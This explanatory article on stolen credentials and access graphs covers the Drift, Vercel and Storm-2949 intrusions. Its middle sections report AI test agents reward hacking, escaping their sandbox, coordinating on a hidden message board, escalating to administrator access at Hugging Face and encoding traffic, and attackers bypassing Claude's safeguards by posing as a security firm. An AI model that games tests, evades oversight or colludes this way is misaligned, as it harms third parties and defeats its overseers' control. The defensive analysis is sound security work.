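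Today, a tool called BloodHound draws a similar graph of identities. It shows which identities can reach a high-value system, as *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes. Attackers can also use the finished graph. Dunagan and colleagues warned that the database behind theirs needed protection, and they published no exact counts above 1,000.

### Storm-2949

In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no snowball attack inside a large enterprise. In May 2026, Microsoft published a detailed account of a broadly similar intrusion into a company's cloud systems. The attackers, a group Microsoft calls Storm-2949, started with employees' accounts and then moved through cloud roles, a vault and stored keys. They did not use or take over an AI agent, but agents also use such roles, vaults and keys.

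Microsoft believes the attackers got the first account by starting a password reset for an employee and persuading that person to approve the login prompts, perhaps by posing as IT support. They then replaced the employee's second factor with their own. They searched the company directory for privileged people and applications, and took three more accounts in the same way. Each account had access to different shared folders, so they downloaded files from all four accounts, in one case taking thousands in a single action.

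Several of these accounts also had privileged roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The attackers wanted the data in one production web application but could not reach it directly, probably because of network restrictions. They used a role to obtain the deployment credentials of several related applications and took over those applications, but this did not get them to the data. One user's account had the Owner role on a vault. Within four minutes, the attackers had changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. Microsoft believes these included the credentials for the production application. The attackers then got into that application.

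The vault also held credentials for a database server behind a firewall. The credentials alone were not enough, so the attackers used an Azure role to change the firewall's rules, copied the data and deleted the altered rules. The basic reach calculation cannot represent this, because it assumes that one credential opens a system by itself. Ammann and colleagues allowed a step to have several conditions, all of which the attacker must meet. An access graph that includes network restrictions needs the same feature.

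Two of the attackers' steps failed for lack of permission. Early on, they tried to add their own credentials to a machine identity so that they would still have access after the company recovered the employees' accounts, but the account they were using did not have the right to add them. Later they took control of a virtual machine, requested a token for the machine's own identity and tried to use it to read the secrets in the vault. The token was genuine, but the identity did not have permission to read them.

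That missing permission removed one link to the vault, but the Owner role on a user's account provided another. To protect the vault, the company would have had to find and close every path to it. A graph can help it find those paths, at least where it knows about the links. Microsoft's security product raised several alerts during the intrusion, and these helped Microsoft's analysts connect the activity across accounts, cloud services and machines.

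### What the graph leaves out

A graph of permissions would not have shown how the attackers got more accounts. They got the other three by deceiving people, so the graph would have had no link to those accounts from the first employee's account. Such a graph also omits undiscovered software flaws and keys in places that nobody has scanned. In all these cases, the real reach is larger than the reach calculated from the graph.

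A plain reach count also treats every known link as certain. In the invented example, suppose a thief with the agent's tokens has an even chance of finding the cloud key before the company notices. The expected number of systems is then 20, which is the 4 that the tokens open plus half of the other 32. But nobody can measure that chance. Phillips and Swiler proposed asking experts, collecting attack statistics and running tests, and they accepted that the results would only be estimates. They therefore recommended looking at the whole set of near-best paths, not just the most likely one.

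These models also leave out time. Ammann and colleagues did not model an attacker being caught, and the reach calculation assumes that a stolen credential keeps working. In practice, tokens expire and companies revoke keys, so a thief may find 30 secrets but have time to use only three. Heat-ray also ignored when people logged in and assumed that they would log in again. To test the opposite assumption, its researchers simulated a network where tickets vanished straight after each login and no login recurred outside the recorded period. An attacker starting from a typical machine could still take over more than 700 others within a day, so a short ticket lifetime alone did not limit the attack much when there were so many links.

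The data behind the graph can also be outdated or false. Heat-ray checked administrator rights only periodically, so it could miss recent changes, and a compromised machine could misreport its own settings. Agents probably make the graph harder to keep current, because each new tool connection adds a credential and an agent may copy secrets between systems every day.

Finally, the count weights every system equally, though one of the 36 might run payroll and another might book meeting rooms. Cutting the reach from 36 systems to 5 is a poor result if the payroll system is one of the five.

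## Tokens stolen from connected applications

Companies put Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, on their websites so that visitors can contact them. Many also connected it to Salesforce, the cloud service where they keep customer records and support cases, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from Salesforce on a large scale. In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel disclosed an intrusion that started with a token stolen from Context.ai, which makes AI agents. As far as anyone has reported, the attackers in both cases used the tokens directly and didn't have to mislead an agent.

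### The theft from Drift

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. According to the summary on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025, more than four months before the attackers began taking customers' records from Salesforce. The attackers used access tokens for Salesloft's GitHub account to look for secrets. Between March and June they downloaded content from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

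CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account, and Mandiant doesn't explain it in its summary either. How the attackers moved from GitHub to AWS is also unclear. Salesloft lists replacing secrets found in code among its repairs, so the attackers may have used a key from a repository to get into AWS, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

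The attackers used the tokens against Salesforce from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported large volumes of data and searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Google believes their main purpose was to collect credentials. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

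On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft wrongly said at the time that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were not affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attackers could open only mailboxes connected to Drift. Google revoked these tokens too, apparently more than a week after the Salesforce ones, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

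### What Cloudflare's logs showed

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was one of the victims. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline, which it had reconstructed from logs. The main entries, in UTC, were these:

| Time | Activity in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Login with the stolen Drift credential, then a request for a list of all record types |
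| 13 August, 19:33 | Request for the structure of support cases, then a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counts of accounts, contacts and users, queries about how staff handle cases, and a check of the limits on automated requests |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Count of all support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:23 | Login from a new network address |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Bulk export of the text of support cases |
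| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deletion of the export job |

A bulk export in Salesforce runs as a job, which the caller creates and can later delete. The attackers deleted their job, hiding what Cloudflare calls the primary evidence. But the log entries for their logins, requests and queries remained, and the deletion added another. Larsen and colleagues likewise report that the attackers' deletions at other victims did not affect the logs.

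Google recommends that Salesforce customers review the activity of the user account Drift connected through, the Drift application's logins, and the events that record its queries. The logins show when and from where someone connected. The queries are more useful for assessing the damage because they show which records the attackers requested. Cloudflare used the queries and other records to establish that the attackers had taken the text of its cases but no attachments.

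The attackers could search their copy of the data on their own machines, so the logs could not show which secrets they found. Cloudflare therefore had to search the same data itself, using tools that scan for known key formats and unusually random strings. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which had been pasted in like the cloud key in the invented case above. Cloudflare replaced all 104, but it couldn't replace customers' keys for other companies' services, so it urged customers to change any credentials they had ever shared in a ticket. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also advised victims to search the exported records, including for login page addresses.

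Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of network addresses, and both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline are on Salesloft's list of malicious ones. Checking the logs against the genuine addresses would have flagged the attackers' first login on 12 August, four and a half days before the export. Cloudflare now recommends restricting such connections by address.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

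In June 2025, Context.ai released a consumer product whose AI agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee approve this access.

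In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It blocked the access, brought in the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers would not have invalidated those tokens, because Google decides whether a token for a Google account is still valid.

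How the intruder got into Context.ai is less certain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* points to a Context.ai employee whose computer was infected with password-stealing malware in February 2026. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, and The Stack reports that the malware took Google Workspace credentials and keys for several other services. Hudson Rock, which sells data on such infections, has no record of another compromise at Context.ai in the period before the breach. The infection is therefore a plausible origin, but not a proven one. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but the statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware.

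According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there entered one of Vercel's own environments. After moving through other systems, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel hasn't explained exactly how the attacker got from the Google account to its internal systems. Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have used single sign-on, credentials found in mail or documents, or another connected tool.

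Customers store environment variables on Vercel so that their websites can use databases, payment services and AI models. Vercel encrypts the variables, but its systems can turn them back into readable text unless a developer has marked them as "sensitive". Trend Micro points out that this marking was off by default. A database password saved with the default settings was therefore readable to anyone with enough internal access. The attacker seems to have been unable to access variables marked as sensitive.

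Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers. It then examined a wider set of requests to its network, along with log entries showing when environment variables were read, and found a small number of additional victims. A log that recorded only changes to the variables would not have shown these reads.

### Excessive permissions and late discovery

Drift and Context.ai both stored tokens for systems that belonged to other people. Drift held OAuth tokens and API keys for business systems that companies had deliberately connected, while Context.ai held tokens that individuals had granted, at least one from a work account. Vercel was a second store in the same chain and held secrets that its own customers had put there.

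Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, which doesn't seem to require permission to export the text of every support case. Cloudflare doesn't say what permissions it had given the connection, though it now advises companies to give vendors only the access they need and never an administrator's account. The excess is more obvious at Vercel, where a tool for making slides and spreadsheets had all the permissions it asked for. That grant covered only one employee's Google account, so the harm to customers also depended on how far the attacker could get from that account and how many secrets Vercel's systems could decrypt.

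Salesloft first gave public notice of the Drift theft on 20 August, saying it had detected a security issue that day. By then, the attackers had been active in its systems for about five months and had been using the tokens against Salesforce for 12 days. The revocation came three days after the export of Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare did not connect Salesloft's notice with its own systems, and learned it was a victim only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, 11 days after the attackers first logged in.

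In the other case, Context.ai noticed its intruder first but overlooked the stolen tokens. Vercel hasn't said who discovered the intrusion into its systems, or when. If the tokens were stolen in March, as Context.ai believes, roughly three to seven weeks passed before Vercel's announcement on 19 April.

One Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, may have received an earlier warning. He said OpenAI told him on 10 April that one of his API keys had leaked, and he said the key had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro stresses that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach then. OpenAI normally sends such warnings when a key appears somewhere public, and nobody has explained how this key would have got there. A company that receives such a warning should probably check the place where it stores the key, even if the vendor hasn't announced a breach.

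### Confirmed intrusions and exposed secrets

The 700 organizations cited for Drift are those that might have been victims. SC Media reported that the attack "affected" more than 700 organizations, a stronger claim than Google made. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September 2025. The true number could be much higher, since some victims may not have gone public.

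Investigators have confirmed that the attackers got into customers' Salesforce accounts and a few mailboxes, but not that they used secrets from the exported records to break into anything else. Google describes the attackers' search for AWS and Snowflake credentials but reports no intrusion that used one, and Cloudflare saw no suspicious activity involving its 104 tokens.

Cloudflare recorded one failed attempt of this kind. On 9 August, three days before the first login to its Salesforce account, the attackers used a secret-scanning program to check whether a customer's Cloudflare token still worked. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know its source but says it could have come from another Drift customer. If so, the attackers were already testing secrets from one victim on another company's service.

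At Vercel, the attacker is confirmed to have moved from the employee's Google account to the readable variables of a limited number of customers. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the attacker gained further access by going through these variables. The company did not specify which internal systems this involved. Vercel's bulletin doesn't report that the attacker used a customer's database password or API key elsewhere.

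Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly contains 10 to 30 environment variables, so a few affected projects could hold dozens of secrets. Not every variable is a secret, and the attacker may never use the secrets that were exposed. Customers still have to replace them, because the attacker may have kept a copy. Vercel warns customers to do this before deleting a project, because a stolen database password still works after the project is gone.

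Vercel's wider review also found several customer accounts with signs of compromise that it considers unrelated to the incident, so counting every suspicious account as a victim of the same attacker would have overstated the damage. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others checked the software packages Vercel publishes and found no tampering.

### Disputed attribution

Google calls the Drift attackers UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1. SC Media treats these as two names for one group, which fits the evidence because both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline also appear in Google's report. Neither company has publicly identified the people behind these tracking labels.

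In the Vercel case, someone using the name ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million (The Hacker News, 2026). The group denied involvement, according to Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved*. Austin Larsen, who co-wrote Google's Drift report, also thought the seller was probably an imposter. Trend Micro could not verify the seller's claim to have source code and databases as well.

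Rauch strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attack, because the attackers moved quickly and knew Vercel's product well. Trend Micro notes that ordinary scripts could explain some of that speed. Vercel has published no evidence that shows whether AI sped up the attack.

### One vendor with many customers' tokens

The attackers spent months in Salesloft's systems, but once they had the tokens, they explored Cloudflare's Salesforce account in less than five days and copied the case text in just over three minutes. They could do the same to every other customer without breaking in again.

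Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel incident a double supply chain attack because the intruder went through two vendors in turn. Vercel's customers had no relationship with Context.ai and no reason to examine its security. Even Vercel could have missed Context.ai in a review of its suppliers, because an employee had signed up individually. To find it, Vercel would have needed to check the list of outside applications that staff had connected to their Google accounts. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other companies could check for it, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of the application's users across many organizations.

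Old grants can be harder to trace. Trend Micro says Google keeps the relevant logs for six months by default on many subscriptions. Context.ai's product had been available for about ten months when Vercel announced the breach, so the log entry for an early user's original approval could already have expired.

One advantage of central storage was that Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off every Drift connection to Salesforce on the same day, without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. They couldn't do this for the API keys that customers had created in other services and given to Drift, so Salesloft had to ask each customer to revoke those keys.

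## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. As in the Drift and Vercel cases, the intruders used exposed credentials to get more powerful ones. By the autumn, criminal and state-backed groups were directing agents to carry out similar intrusions.

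### The test and its shared account

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes that the company meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, did most of what followed, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

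Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, which is much the same as the specification gaming NIST warned about in January.

The agents could install software through an internal package service, Artifactory. OpenAI had given them a credential for it that many research workloads shared. In May, agents began using the credential to leave notes for each other in Artifactory. The credential let them write files there, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw.

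On 26 June, agents used the shared credential to obtain a genuine refresh token, then exploited a flaw in the service to exchange it for a working administrator token. An agent used that token to create a permanent user account. On an access graph, the flaw would be a link between the shared credential, which many workloads held, and control of the whole service.

OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July, took the service offline and removed the shared credential from new workloads. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. They also started a new message board. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the part of the service they used for the board did not require a login.

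### From 14 user tokens to administrative access

On 10 July, an agent found 14 ordinary users' working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The agent checked that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens on the message board, where agents in later test runs could retrieve them.

Although a user's token doesn't give access to Hugging Face's internal systems, it lets its holder upload datasets, which the company's production machines process. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a specially crafted dataset caused one of these machines to return its environment variables, which included production credentials. Microsoft's lab test of Claude Code had exposed a key in much the same way. Within half an hour of the leak, the Hugging Face credentials were on the message board.

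That afternoon, a second flaw let the agents run their own commands on the machines, and they eventually did so on 41 of them. Shortly before midnight, an agent used one machine's service-account token to read another secret, the credential of a connector for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run programs in containers). With that credential, the agent could list about 54 destinations.

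noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's own report of 27 July, explains why this credential was so powerful. A provisioning error had put the connector's account in a group with full administrative rights, so one stolen secret gave administrative access to several clusters. The agents did not take over all 54 destinations. OpenAI describes the access they gained at this point as equivalent to an administrator's but limited to reading an inventory. Early on 12 July, agents went further and started programs of their own in two connected clusters.

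According to OpenAI, the agents went from their first command on a single machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They had already held the 14 user tokens for about 30 hours before that first command, so revoking the tokens promptly might have stopped this route. But agents had found six other exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, and they might well have found more.

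Once inside, the agents collected credentials for several other systems:

| Credential | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|
| Key for the company's private network | Connected an outside machine to the network and got around the protections on source code |
| Key for the code repositories | Entered private repositories, changed one and opened a draft code change, which never became part of the product |
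| Token-signing material | Made a valid token and used it to download a 731 MB private file |
| Messaging-platform tokens | Confirmed that they worked |

They also obtained database credentials and dozens of API keys for other companies' services. Each new set of credentials would start another round of the reach calculation described earlier, and here several rounds took place within a day.

The signing key was especially valuable because it let the agents make valid tokens whenever they needed them. Short token lifetimes give little protection against this, and revoking tokens one by one doesn't help, so the company has to replace the key.

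The loss of customer data was small compared with this access. In excerpts reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets. The agents also read some operational records about searches, and OpenAI reports they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. The agents' narrow goal probably limited the harm more than Hugging Face's permissions did, since a criminal with the same credentials would have had reasons to take much more.

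### Temporary credentials with limited permissions

An agent running on GPT-5.6 obtained temporary credentials from a production machine. According to OpenAI, the credentials identified the agent as that machine and let it read the records of the machine and the program running there. When the agent tried to list more of the cluster and read the cluster's secrets, the system refused because the agent lacked permission.

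The Storm-2949 intruders had similarly been denied access at a vault, and in both cases there was another way to gain access. At Hugging Face, a service-account token on a compromised machine could read the connector's secret. noze adds that an agent used credentials from a machine to request new service-account tokens. Even if a credential cannot read secrets, an intruder may be able to use it to obtain another that does have access.

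The message board made such refusals less effective, because an agent whose own credentials didn't work could look for one that another agent had posted. One GPT-5.6 agent found a production credential this way and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The agents had effectively pooled the access their starting credentials gave them, so limiting what any one agent could find did not limit the whole group.

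### The detection record

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was testing which network services would respond. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The alert may have seemed less serious because a test of hacking skills is expected to produce suspicious traffic.

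The alert on 5 July came after the agents overloaded the package service and caused an outage. This time responders found an unauthorized user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, and reported the flaw to its developer the next day. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC. The response had dealt with one credential and one flaw, but the agents were still trying to get out and still had a service they could use to do it.

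Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company says that its systems use language models to sort through security alerts, and that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. But noze reports from the later timeline that this correlation was missing while the attack was under way. Several security tools had produced signals, but nobody had raised their priority enough for them to be connected. Both accounts can be true if the signals were correlated late. The agents moved through the clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

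The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. While doing this, the team recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. It compared them with Hugging Face's platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from a four-and-a-half-day period. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

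The agents had encoded much of their traffic, which made it difficult to work out which credentials they had exposed. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the encoding. A company that searches its logs only for readable keys after such an intrusion could therefore leave most of the stolen keys in use.

Hugging Face used AI for this analysis too. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack records. It then ran an open model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from going to another company.

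Even after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the answer. It had detected unusual identity-related calls from accounts linked to the package service. The calls were part of a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says contributed nothing to the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents based on a different research model had found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and had used it to create a new administrator token for themselves.

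More than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store, including credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the active tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. They later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone's account at another company. The investigators asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

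OpenAI made the link by comparing records of stolen credentials, which it did only because it was trying to get the credentials revoked. It might have made the link sooner if it had treated the message board as a serious incident in June. The company says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly, but it comes from the company that missed the earlier signs. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and no one did that on 27 June.

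### Earlier use of agents by attackers

The first well-known intrusion carried out mostly by AI agents was deliberate. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

In *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, Knutsson describes how Claude harvested credentials, identified accounts with high privileges and wrote notes for later use on what it had stolen. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people approved the major decisions. The operators had bypassed the model's safeguards partly by posing as a legitimate security company.

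Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports that the attackers had to check its results carefully. OpenAI's agents tested the 14 user tokens themselves before posting them, so the others on the message board received confirmed tokens.

### ARTEX and the five-minute intrusion

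ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Its developer released it on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. It does not include a model, so its operator connects it to one from another company. The operator states a goal in plain language, and several agents divide up the work.

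*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* explains that ARTEX keeps two graphs, one of the target's systems and one of the steps it has tried and the flaws it has found, and that each new result prompts a planning agent to choose the next step. These graphs are close to the access graph a defender would draw, except that the attacker builds its version from successful and failed attempts during the intrusion.

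In early November 2026, Microsoft described a case in which an agent searched public GitHub repositories and found a client secret, a credential that an application uses to prove its identity. The agent used the secret to sign in to the company's Microsoft cloud as a service principal, a machine identity. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from the company's vault. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that one batch of requests to the vault failed because the agent used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the same credentials and the correct version.

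The article, by GitGuardian's staff, presents this as an agent correcting itself without human help. Microsoft was more careful, treating the failed and successful requests as signs of adaptive behaviour, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). Infobae also reports that the five minutes describe one observed case, not an average.

It is also unclear whether the agent ran on ARTEX. Help Net Security says the intrusion was part of an ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general. Microsoft does link ARTEX to other campaigns of the same kind. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* quotes the company as saying that attackers had used ARTEX to search public repositories for exposed secrets.

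The five minutes began when the agent started searching. The secret might have leaked days or years earlier, which would have given the company time to revoke it. Once the agent had found it, though, a person hardly had time to read an alert, let alone replace a credential that other programs might depend on.

To test how readily such an agent finds secrets, GitGuardian researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave it to a version of ARTEX without a dedicated secret scanner. In every run where the agent investigated the repository, it started looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine, even when the researchers asked only for a general security assessment. One of the keys it recovered had been deleted in the next saved change but remained in the project's history. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test doesn't show what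 would have happened if it had used them. GitGuardian built the repository itself, so real projects could be harder to search.

### The FBI alert and stolen vendor credentials

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers were using ARTEX AI agents against organizations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some of these intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said that people with little technical skill could use ARTEX to attack several targets at once. The developer had withdrawn the original code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version were still circulating.

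One campaign in the alert closely resembles the theft from Drift. ConnectWise runs a service that backs up customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, and the customers' IT providers had given it broad rights to mail, files and conversations. In mid-October, attackers stole the credentials of several ConnectWise applications and used the rights that customers had already granted.

Reports of the damage differ. The Vanguard USA, citing the FBI, says the theft gave access to more than 2,250 customers' environments. Clubic's *Le FBI alerte sur l’usage de l’IA dans des attaques* says the attackers tried to enter that many environments, and that the security firm Huntress counted at least 162 compromised business accounts. As with Drift, the larger number is probably how many customers the stolen credentials put at risk, not how many customers' environments the attackers are known to have entered.

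The FBI told affected companies to check the application's sign-ins going back to at least 1 October, including failed ones, and to search for the application by its fixed identifier instead of its display name. It also told them to look for new credentials, applications, consents and role changes, because an intruder can use these to keep access after the company revokes the original credential. Huntress had found accounts where the intruders had changed credentials for this purpose.

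Attackers can also run their agents on stolen keys for AI models, leaving the keys' owners to pay for the use. Amazon reported that attackers in one ARTEX campaign did this with agents that searched for more keys. The theft of METR's key had shown how expensive such use can become for a single owner. In the ARTEX campaign, it also helped the attackers find more victims.

Amazon learned of this through decoys it had set up to imitate the interfaces of popular AI models. ARTEX agents sent requests to these decoys between 3 October and 5 November, and the requests contained records of the agents' campaigns.

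Some agent-driven intrusions are slower. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case from Barracuda, a security company, in which an intrusion began with an unused cloud key, spread through several systems and tokens, and compromised about ten cloud accounts. No one detected it for 44 hours. A person could have had time to intervene if someone had been watching the key.

### Agents directed by attackers and agents exceeding a test

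The people who used ARTEX and Claude Code for these intrusions chose their targets and wanted the agents to break in. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve exercises inside a sandbox, and the agents chose Hugging Face because they expected to find answers there. This difference affects who is responsible and how to prevent another case, but it was hard for the victim to see. On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion, and it reported the incident to law enforcement as it would any other attack.

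Access logs record the actions taken with a credential, but they don't usually show whether a criminal requested an action or an agent chose it to finish a task. In this case, the evidence of purpose was in OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning and messages. A company that runs agents therefore needs to keep such records and be able to match them with the logs of the systems its agents use.

The operator of a test can also stop its own agents. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely by 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Victims of criminal agents cannot stop the agents themselves, so they have to revoke the credentials, close the access paths and hope that the attackers have not kept another way in.

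Safeguards in the model also work differently in the two cases. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and controls could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This suggests that the test's configuration contributed greatly to the incident, though the figure is OpenAI's own. An attacker, however, can choose a model with fewer restrictions. The FBI found that most ARTEX operators used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, partly because these seemed to have no guardrails when the operator described the work as penetration testing.

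### New scale, mostly familiar weaknesses

Most of the credential problems in these cases were ordinary. Users had published tokens, machines stored production secrets in environment variables, and an administrator had given a connector too many rights. Hugging Face says in its timeline that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws. Elastic, which sells detection software, calls the attack path familiar and says its existing rules already look for this behaviour. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX.

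AI agents changed how many paths an intruder could try and how quickly it could replace one that failed. Most of the 17,600 actions the agents took at Hugging Face and on the way there achieved nothing. They took 7,677 on 11 July alone, and the successful ones were hidden among the failures. Human groups can also share passwords and divide up work, but OpenAI's agents had started on separate tasks and began to cooperate without anyone asking them to. They also passed working credentials to agents that had not yet started, so ending one test run did not remove the credentials found during it.

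noze concludes that identities were the decisive weakness at Hugging Face, and that code was not. This fits the later stages, when the misconfigured connector gave the agents more than any single flaw had. But it understates how they got there. The agents left OpenAI's environment through previously unknown flaws in the package service, and the 14 user tokens would not have opened Hugging Face's production machines without flaws in how those machines processed datasets. Better control of credentials could have kept the agents out of most of the clusters, though it would not have kept them off the first machine.

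## What an access log records

Investigators reconstructed most of these intrusions from access logs, but many services record enough detail for this only if the customer has asked for it beforehand.

### The entry for a single request

Suppose the bug-report agent is looking into the failed export and opens the customer's latest export file, which the company keeps in Amazon's cloud storage. The agent's program uses temporary credentials from its cloud role. A complete entry for this one read would look like this:

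| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October, 09:14:09 UTC | What happened just before and after? |
| Credential identifier | Key ID ending in 7Q2F | Which credential should the company revoke, and what else did its holder do? |
| Machine identity | Role "bug-report-agent" | Whose permissions applied? |
| User represented | The support employee who assigned the ticket | Who wanted this, and was that person allowed to see the file? |
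| Source | A network address and the name of the client software | Did the request come from the agent's own server? |
| Action | Read | Did the caller look at something, change it or delete it? |
| Resource | Customer 4471's latest export | Whose data is affected? |
| Result | Allowed | Did the request succeed? |
| Amount of data | 28 KB | Did the caller take one file or far more? |
| Task identifier | T-5521 | Which of the agent's jobs was this part of? |

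An access log has to identify a credential without storing the credential itself, or anyone who can read the log could use it. GitHub records a hash of each token, along with the token's type and scopes. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, someone who learns that a token has leaked can compute the same hash and search for every event associated with it. A company should therefore compute the hash before it deletes its copy of the token.

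The log should also record refused requests. They can show what an intruder was looking for, and the company can see from a refusal that that attempt exposed nothing.

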